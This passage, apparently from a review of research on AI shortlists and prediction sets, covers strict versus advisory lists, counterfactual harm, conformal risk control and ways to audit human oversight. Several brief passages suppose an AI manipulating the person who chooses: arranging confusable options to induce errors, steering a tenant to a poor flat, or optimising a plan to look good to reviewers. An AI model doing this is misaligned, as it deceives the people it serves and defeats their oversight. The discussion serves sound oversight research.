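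With well-chosen settings, people using the strict lists did better than people alone, the classifier alone, or people using advisory lists. Choosing a label outside the list can help when the correct label is missing, but it gives a wrong answer when the correct label is on the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, a later paper by De Toni and colleagues, reports that with advisory lists, people who answered wrongly with the correct label on their list consistently outnumbered those who found the correct label when it was missing from theirs.

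This is to be expected when the list is usually right. If it includes the correct label 95 percent of the time, choosing a label outside it can help in at most one case in 20, and the person has to recognise which one. The finding is much weaker evidence about lists without such a guarantee, or about experts who know something important that the classifier doesn't.

### Lists that avoid a person's confusions

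Conformal lists are built by adding labels in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues showed that this can be far from the best list for a particular person to choose from. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent chance of having disease A, 35 percent of B and 25 percent of C. The doctor never confuses B with C, but often confuses either with A.

If the list shows all three diseases, the doctor is right 49 percent of the time, which is the best any conformal list can achieve here. The best list overall leaves out the most likely disease and shows only B and C. The doctor then chooses correctly whenever a patient has B or C, which is 60 percent of the time.

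It also guarantees a wrong answer for every patient with disease A, including those the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* aims to limit such cases. A hospital would have good reason to reject such a list, even though it produces the most correct diagnoses.

The best list is also hard to compute. In the extreme case that De Toni and colleagues use in their proof, it is the largest group of labels that the person never confuses with one another. Finding that group is the same as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, a problem known to be hard. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

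Their practical alternative is a *greedy* method, which builds a list one label at a time. Starting from an empty list, it adds at each step whichever label most improves the person's estimated accuracy. It first does this with only the most likely label available, then starts again with the two most likely, then the three most likely, and so on, and keeps the best list it finds. The person's estimated accuracy with this list is never lower than with a conformal list, and in their tests the method did as well as checking every possible list.

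The test used photographs with 16 possible labels and four levels of added noise. A simulated person chose from each list. The simulation was based on the errors real people had made when they labelled the photographs without help.

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | With best conformal lists | With greedy lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
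| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The gains are large, even in the last row, where the classifier is 19 points more accurate than the person. In another test, with artificial data, the classifier was right 90 percent of the time and the simulated person 45 percent. The pair reached just under 90 percent with conformal lists, so the person added nothing, but almost 94 percent with greedy lists.

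These figures are probably optimistic. The simulation assumes that when a label is removed from the list, the person's picks spread over the remaining labels in fixed proportions. Real people often violate this assumption, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The greedy method also had an exact description of the simulated person, and for the conformal lists, De Toni and colleagues reported the setting that did best on the test images.

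To work well, the greedy method needs a table of how often the person mistakes each label for another. An AI could use that table to help the person by keeping easily confused options apart, or to make a wrong choice more likely by putting them side by side.

### The wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested strict lists on a series of decisions that affect one another, unlike labelling a photograph, which is a single decision with a correct answer. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire.

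The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread from the others. A round ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. An AI that had learned the game rated how useful it would be to put out each burning tile, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player could choose only from the tiles the system left highlighted.

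The system used a noisy near-best rule. Before applying the margin, it added a small random boost to the score of every tile except the AI's top one. With a margin of 0, the AI made nearly every decision, and with a margin of 1, the player could choose any burning tile.

The boost helps with tuning because it makes average results change smoothly with the margin, so a few tests also provide information about nearby margins. Without it, a tiny change in the margin could suddenly add or remove a tile in many rounds. The tuning method splits the range of margins in half, tests the middle of each half, discards any part that does clearly worse than the best, and splits what remains again. On data from the study, this method found a good margin in fewer rounds than one that spread its tests evenly.

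Players did best with margins around 0.1, scoring 29.65 percent better than people playing alone and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. The score is roughly minus the number of tiles lost to the fire, so for every 100 tiles that people alone would lose, the AI alone would lose about 72, and the two together about 70. Most of the improvement over people alone came from the AI, and the person's choices saved about two more tiles.

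In the model with two rankings, an AI this far ahead of the person would do better alone. The game differs because the length of the list varies. Suppose an AI finds the right move 95 percent of the time in the four-fifths of situations where its scores are far apart, and 55 percent of the time in the rest, so 87 percent overall. A person choosing between its top two moves is right 70 percent of the time in every situation. The pair is then right 70 percent of the time if the person always chooses, but 90 percent if the person chooses only when the AI's scores are close.

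A person can be much less accurate than the AI overall and still help, as long as they are better in the cases where the AI is unsure and the AI can tell which cases those are. The second condition is hard to meet. An AI that is confidently wrong will show a list of one, so the person cannot correct it, and deferral has the same weakness. The near-best rule can make the combined choice go round in circles, but the study suggests that, in this game, letting the AI's lead over its second choice determine who decides was worth more than consistency would have been.

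Straitouri and colleagues note that their method should never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because the margins it can choose from include both extremes. That is true if there is enough data for tuning. A company whose AI fights thousands of similar fires could collect enough, but a board that approves one factory every few years could not. Choosing the best of many margins and measuring its benefit on the same results also tends to exaggerate that benefit a little, because the best-looking of many options tends to be worse than it looks. This could matter for a gain of 2.31 percent over the AI, although a statistical test found the difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

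The study used a single toy game. The players were people recruited online, not firefighters, and they had no information about the fire that the AI couldn't have had. A real fire officer might know that a road is blocked or a crew is exhausted. That knowledge could make the officer's choice more valuable, but it would also mean that restricting the officer to a strict list would do more harm.

### Studies with professionals

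Most research on professionals is about doctors, and it generally compares how they perform with and without an AI's help. This tests whether the AI helps the person perform better, which Song and colleagues call *uplift*, but not whether the pair performs better than the AI alone.

The results vary. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which doctors could name up to three diagnoses. They included the correct one in 65 percent of consultations without the AI and 75 percent with it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, though the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from 2.7 to 22.6 points.

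In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the correct diagnosis among their top three for 181 of 240 scans without AI assistance and 188 of 240 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The least experienced radiologists improved the most, which would make sense if the AI mainly supplied knowledge that their more experienced colleagues already had.

A trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan tested something closer to a shortlist. According to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, doctors read 16 written cases and had two minutes to give up to three diagnoses for each. One group also saw an AI's list of ten diagnoses. A follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that doctors who saw the list gave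 significantly more answers that matched it. Senior doctors and those who didn't trust the AI were reluctant to accept its suggestions.

The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in only half of the cases. The list was advisory, so doctors could still write down a disease that wasn't on it. If they had been required to choose from the list, even the best doctor could have been right in at most 50 percent of cases. Strict lists worked in the image-labelling study because calibration made it rare for the correct label to be missing. A hospital that wanted the same benefit would have to show that its lists almost always include the correct diagnosis before requiring doctors to choose from them.

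## How to assess choices made from a shortlist

When a person chooses from an AI's shortlist, the easiest things to measure are how often they accept its top suggestion, how often they override it, and how satisfied they are, but these measures can't show what the list left out. Suppose a recruiter sees ten of 600 applicants and hires one. If the other 590 had been much stronger and the AI had still listed the same ten, the recruiter would have hired the same person and reported the same satisfaction. Any measure based only on the list and the person's response to it has this limitation.

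The override rate is zero by design when a person must choose from the shortlist. If the list is only advisory, picks from outside it provide some information, but only about options the person sought out and looked at.

### Agreement, overrides and confidence

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, makes better use of override rates by comparing them with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. For a shortlist, though, the measured errors would have to include omissions, which someone must first find. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

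These measures are weak even when the mistake is on the screen. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors overall, 40 percent when the AI had missed something and 51 percent when it had reported something that wasn't there. They revised 17 percent of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21 percent when it was wrong, so an observer who saw only the revisions could hardly have told the good assessments from the bad ones.

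Confidence is not reliable evidence that a person chose well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the relevant information has to be available and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A shortlist can fail the first requirement, because even a vigilant recruiter can't notice an applicant who was left off it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers and on how competent those reviewers are.

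### Whether the best option was shown, and whether it was picked

When there is a best option, a person choosing from a strict list can get it only if the list includes it. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(best option picked) = P(best option shown) × P(best option picked, given that it is shown)

In Donahue and colleagues' three-option model, when the AI and the person are equally accurate, a shortlist of two includes the best option 91.0 percent of the time. When it does, the person picks that option 76.1 percent of the time, so together they choose the best option 69.3 percent of the time. The length of the list affects how much of the risk of missing the best option comes from the list and how much from the person's choice.

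| Options shown | Best option shown | Picked once shown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 100% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Lists of one and three options have the same overall accuracy, but the failures with one option all come from the AI leaving out the right option, while those with three all come from the person choosing wrongly. A designer couldn't tell from overall accuracy alone whether to improve the AI's ranking or give the person more time.

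The split also shows a flaw in tests that give people lists known to contain the right answer. These tests measure only how often people pick the right answer when it is listed, which is the 76.1 percent. An AI that omitted the right answer half the time would get the same result, as long as the lists that did include it were equally hard to choose from.

### Cases the list spoils and cases it rescues

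The split doesn't reveal whether the person would have done better without the list. For that, each case has to be compared with what the same person would have picked alone. Out of 100 cases in the three-option model, the averages are:

| | Right with the list | Wrong with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Wrong alone | 8.8 | 24.7 |

In 6.0 cases, the person would have picked the best option, but the AI left it off the list. In 8.8 cases, the person would have picked a wrong option, but the AI removed it and their next choice was the best one. The net gain is 2.8 cases, but the list changes whether the person is right in nearly 15.

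The AI leaves out the best option in 9.0 cases, but the person would have chosen wrongly in 3.0 of them anyway, so the omission turns a correct choice into a wrong one in only 6.0. With the same number of omissions, that figure could range from zero, if the person would have chosen wrongly in all nine cases, to nine, if the person would have chosen correctly in all of them.

An ordinary trial can't show how many cases a list spoils and how many it rescues. If half the participants used the list and the other half worked alone, the researchers would find success rates of 69.3 percent with the list and 66.5 percent without it. Those rates are compatible with a list that spoils no cases and rescues 2.8 in 100, but also with one that spoils 30.7 and rescues 33.5. A hospital might accept the first list and refuse the second, although their average accuracy is identical.

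### Counterfactual harm

The spoiled cases are instances of *counterfactual harm*, which *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez, defines formally. Let y be the correct answer, ŷ the person's answer without a list, and ŷ(λ) the answer the same person would have given with the list that threshold λ produces. The harm in one case is

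max{0, 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(λ) = y]}

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 when the person is right alone and would have been wrong with the list, and 0 otherwise. Since nobody can be sure what the person would have done with the list, the full definition takes the expected value of this quantity, given what the person did alone. Its average over all cases, H(λ), is the share of cases that the list spoils.

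Richens and colleagues had earlier defined harm by starting from decisions made with the system and considering how people would have done without it. Under that definition, a hospital would have to expose patients to the system to measure its harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez start from unaided decisions so that the hospital can estimate the harm beforehand.

Either way, one of the two answers is hypothetical, so the assessment has to rely on an assumption about it. Asking a doctor to diagnose the same patient twice doesn't solve this, because the doctor may remember the case.

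### Measuring harm from unaided choices

The assumption they use is *counterfactual monotonicity*, which comes from the earlier image-labelling paper, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. Take a long list T and a shorter list S drawn from it, both containing the correct answer y. If a person would pick y from T, they would also pick it from S, with everything else held fixed:

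if y ∈ S ⊆ T and h(T) = y, then h(S) = y

This condition is contraction consistency, applied only to the person's own rule h and only to correct answers. A person who picks a correct answer from a shortlist must still pick it when other options are removed, but may switch freely between wrong answers. Anyone who chooses by a fixed ranking meets the condition. It doesn't require the AI to be consistent, so it can hold even when a top-k rule makes the combined choice inconsistent.

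With this assumption, working out the harm takes three steps. If the person is wrong alone, the list can't make things worse. If they are right alone and the correct answer is on the list, they pick it again, because the list is a smaller part of the menu. If they are right alone and a strict list omits the correct answer, they are certain to be wrong. So the harm in a case is simply

1[ŷ = y and y is not on the list]

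Researchers can calculate it from people's unaided answers, the correct answers, and the lists the system would have produced, so nobody has to use the system. In the three-option model, the formula gives exactly the 6.0 spoiled cases in 100.

The formula fails for people whose choices depend on what else is available. Suppose the steak is the best dish in the restaurant with the frog's legs. The diner picks it from the full menu, but picks the salmon from a shortlist of salmon and steak. The shortlist has turned a correct choice into a wrong one, but the formula counts no harm because the steak was on the list. Whether unaided choices are enough to measure harm therefore depends on how consistent the person is. No experiment can fully verify that consistency, because it would have to observe the same person making the same choice under two conditions at once. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez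 advise caution about using the formula when the stakes are high.

### A weaker assumption that experiments can test

*Interventional monotonicity* concerns success rates instead of individual choices. For a given case and correct answer, if both lists contain that answer, people must be at least as likely to choose it from the shorter list as from the longer one. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different lists.

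Counterfactual monotonicity implies the interventional version, but not the reverse. Suppose 70 people in 100 pick the right answer from a long list, and 80 from a short one. All 70 might still be right with the short list, along with 10 others. Or only 50 of them might still be right, along with 30 others, in which case the short list led 20 people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The success rates are the same in both cases.

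The image-labelling data broadly supported the weaker assumption. There were too few answers to test each image, so the researchers grouped images with the same label by difficulty and also compared more and less skilled people. As long as the task wasn't too easy, people were more accurate with smaller lists that contained the correct label. Individual images could still break this pattern without it showing in the group average.

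The price of the weaker assumption is that it gives only a range for the harm:

- H(λ) is at least the share of cases where the person is right alone and the list omits the correct answer.
- H(λ) is at most that share plus the share where the person is wrong alone and the list includes the correct answer.

The lower limit is the earlier formula. The upper limit allows for people who would have been right alone but choose wrongly from a list that includes the right answer. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but under interventional monotonicity, the failure rate with a list that includes the right answer can't exceed the failure rate without a list.

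In the three-option model, the harm could be anywhere from 6.0 to 36.5 percent, a range too wide to be much use. A trial in which people use the lists narrows it. In 21.7 percent of cases, people fail although the answer is on their list. The harm can't exceed the lower limit by more than that, so the upper limit falls to 27.7 percent.

### Setting a limit on harm

Suppose a hospital will accept harm in at most a share α of cases, and counterfactual monotonicity holds. It collects n past cases with a known diagnosis and a doctor's unaided answer. For each threshold λ, it counts the cases where the doctor was right and the list would have omitted the diagnosis. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

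(spoiled cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the next patient being spoiled too. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1 percent, the lists may spoil at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 cases, even a record with no spoiled cases isn't enough to certify that limit. Every higher threshold is also safe, because it only adds options to the lists.

This procedure is a form of *conformal risk control*, which extends the calibration behind prediction sets from omissions to other kinds of error. The harm limit does not count omissions in cases the doctor would have got wrong, so it can allow shorter lists. As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds only on average and only if new patients and doctors resemble those in past cases.

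Under the weaker assumption, the hospital must control both parts of the upper limit on harm. Longer lists reduce the share of cases where the doctor is right and the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, but increase the share where the doctor is wrong and the correct diagnosis is listed. The hospital divides α between the two and gets a range of acceptable thresholds, which may be empty. A list of every possible diagnosis causes no harm, yet its calculated upper limit equals the doctor's unaided error rate.

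Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the procedure on the noisy photographs from the image-labelling study, using five classifiers. They found three things, assuming counterfactual monotonicity:

- Every system that narrowed the set of labels caused some harm.
- The procedure usually kept harm within the limit, though it also rejected some thresholds that would have been safe. Larger samples of past cases reduced this waste.
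- With a 1 percent limit, the most accurate settings broke the limit on the harder images, where people working alone were right about 77 percent of the time. On the easier images there was hardly any conflict between accuracy and harm.

The breach seems to have been small, since the paper notes that settings with harm close to 1 percent were the most accurate. Data from people who actually used the lists showed the same pattern of accuracy and harm. But in both cases the researchers calculated the harm with the formula rather than observing it. When they relied on the weaker assumption instead, the upper limit on harm for the best classifier on the harder images was about 23 percent at every threshold, so the results don't justify promising a hospital a limit of 1 percent.

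### Starting from the person's own list

The person could also propose options first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which the person writes down a set of plausible answers and the AI removes some and adds others. Its designers set two limits: the AI may drop the correct answer in at most a share ε of the cases where the person included it, and must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases where the person left it out. Within these limits, the AI keeps the final set as small as possible.

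The best method provably uses two fixed thresholds for the AI's probability, one for answers the person proposed and one for answers they didn't. An answer joins the final set if its probability meets the threshold that applies to it. For instance, a doctor's own suggestion might stay in the set with a probability of 2 percent, while a new one needs 20 percent. The designers set the thresholds by dividing past cases according to whether the person's set contained the right answer and calibrating each group separately.

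On the noisiest photographs, the human sets held two labels and included the correct one 80 percent of the time. The AI had to keep at least 95 percent of those correct labels and recover 70 percent of the ones the humans had missed. (The results table labels the 70 percent as δ, but the results fit only if it is the recovery rate.) In 100 cases, that means losing about four correct labels and recovering about 14. The final sets included the correct label 90 percent of the time and held 1.49 labels on average, compared with 1.65 for sets of similar accuracy that the AI made alone. That is a modest reduction, and each human set combined several people's most common answers instead of coming from one person. The experiment also didn't test which labels people would pick from the final sets.

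*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 50 people estimated how many shapes of a given kind were in a picture they saw for one second. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's set, looked again briefly and revised the range. The AI's set was advisory. In one version of the system, people whose range contained the right number dropped that number 5.1 percent of the time when the AI's sets included it and 35.3 percent when they didn't. In another version, people whose range had missed the right number added it 35.8 percent of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4 percent when it didn't.

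So an advisory list that omits the correct answer can lead a person to abandon it, even though they are free to keep it. The formula for strict lists would overstate the harm here, because it assumes that every such omission leads to a wrong choice. The comparison probably overstates the AI's influence too, because the AI is more likely to miss the number in confusing pictures, and people may be more inclined to change their minds about those anyway.

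In a conversation, "the person had the right answer" can mean that it is in their latest set, that they have insisted on it twice, or that they have mentioned it once. Noorani and colleagues let users choose which definition applies. Their system then adjusts its thresholds after every case, so the promised error rates hold in the long run even if people change how they use it. However, it must be given the correct answer after each case, and the researchers acknowledge that sets of candidate answers may not suit open-ended tasks. Both limitations apply to a factory plan, which is open-ended and can't be checked afterward against a known correct answer.

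### Logging menus and lists

For decisions like hiring or planning, an auditor has to combine several tests. Regulation may push companies towards this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. If a checklist only covers whether a person makes the final choice, an AI that steers a tenant to the flat they rank 60th would pass.

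Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, which means looking for problems across many cases. Testing shortlists is mostly systemic, because a recruiter can't see a pattern of omissions in one list. Someone other than the recruiter should probably do the testing.

The first step is to log the full menu of options, the shortlist in the order shown, the AI's scores, the model version and the final pick. If the right answer emerges later, as with many diagnoses, an auditor can use the log to calculate the share of shortlists that included it. In hiring, the log can show whether a group such as older applicants is common on the menu but rare on the shortlists. But hiring has no correct answer to check against, so the log can't show whether the applicants left out were better than those listed. An auditor can get some idea by mixing a random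 sample of the omitted applicants with listed ones and asking experts to grade them all without knowing who was listed. With a coding agent, there is no full menu to log or sample.

The log should also record what the chooser examined. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on reviewing AI-written briefs. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer hadn't looked. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when believing that 3 percent of the briefs had errors, but looked something up in all 40 reviews with the true figure, 30 percent.

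### Putting excluded options back

A more direct test is to take a random option the AI excluded and add it to some lists, unmarked and in a random position. If recruiters often pick the added applicant, the AI is leaving out people they would prefer, which agreement rates can't show.

It takes many trials to show that a recruiter would rarely prefer an excluded applicant. To decide when review is unnecessary, *Counting the Bandages* uses the rule that about 3/q checks without an error show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below q. In its test, 140 briefs without an error put the rate below 2.1 percent, though they came from only 20 sets of documents and so weren't fully independent. Suppose an auditor adds a random excluded applicant to the shortlist in each of 300 trials, and the recruiter never picks the added applicant. By the same rule, this would show with the same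 confidence that the recruiter has a less than 1 percent chance of preferring a random excluded applicant. But 1 percent of 590 excluded applicants is about six people. If three of the 590 would beat everyone on the list, the auditor would need about 590 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them picked.

Drawing more often from just below the cut-off makes the test more efficient if the AI's scores are roughly right. Some draws should still come from the whole menu, because concentrating on the cut-off makes the test worse if the AI's scores are badly wrong for some kinds of applicant.

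When no correct answer is known, picking the added option shows that the person prefers it, not that it is better. For example, the AI may have excluded a program because of a security flaw that the programmer can't see. The added option can also act as a decoy and change which of the other options the person prefers.

Auditors can also plant bad options, to test the chooser instead of the list. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch over time, with and without the machine's help. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can overstate detection, presumably because they are often easier to spot than natural ones. A bad plan that a capable model has optimised to look good would be even harder to spot. The auditor must be able to withdraw a planted option before anyone acts on it.

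### Repeating choices with small changes

To test consistency, the auditor removes an option that the person didn't pick and runs the process again. This would catch the manager who switches from b to c when applicant a withdraws. The auditor can also divide the menu into different batches and see whether the winner changes. A computer can easily remake the shortlist thousands of times, and the person needs to choose again only when the shortlist has changed in a way that might matter.

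People also change their minds for no particular reason, so the auditor should repeat some choices with nothing changed. If people switch 10 percent of the time when the list is identical and 14 percent when an option they didn't pick is removed, only the extra four points are evidence about the removal. The auditor should repeat some of the model's runs unchanged too. The experiment in *Beyond accuracy* included unchanged repeats, but they ran about five months later on a model that the provider might have updated in the meantime, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of different settings from the effect of time.

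These tests don't need a correct answer, because they compare the process with itself. That also means they can't detect a process that is consistently bad, such as one with a badly chosen bar. Where correct answers exist, the results help to judge the harm formula. If people abandon a right answer more often when the auditor removes a wrong one than in the unchanged repeats, counts based on their unaided choices will miss some of the harm.

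### Deciding some cases without a list

The remaining test is to send a random share of cases to people who work without a list. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes performance with and without oversight among its proposed measures. For a shortlist, the equivalent is to compare the results of the person and the AI together with those of the person alone and, where it is safe, the AI alone. These comparisons show whether the person or the AI is adding anything.

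Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 66.5 to 69.3 percent in the three-option model, an auditor would need about 4,500 cases with the list and another 4,500 without it. Recording each person's own answer before they see the list, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, cuts this to about 1,500 cases, because each person then serves as their own comparison. It also lets the auditor count spoiled and rescued cases directly. The count is imperfect because people who have already committed to an answer may defend it, and so use the list differently than if they had seen it first.

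Because nobody can read 600 applications for every audited vacancy, an employer could test the AI on random menus of 20 or 30 applicants, which a recruiter can judge in full. The test would show how often the AI leaves out the recruiter's favourite and so fails the standard that Elkind and colleagues call recovery. But an AI that does well with 30 applicants may still do badly with 600.

If there is no correct answer, the auditor can ask independent experts to compare picks made from a list with picks made without one, and not tell them which is which. This shows which picks the experts prefer, but it fails when they share the chooser's weaknesses, because a plan the AI has optimised to impress a board may also impress the experts. Following up the results for several years would help, but a company that builds only one of two factory plans never learns how the other would have turned out.

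Researchers have not yet tried most of these tests on real shortlists. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee these systems at work.
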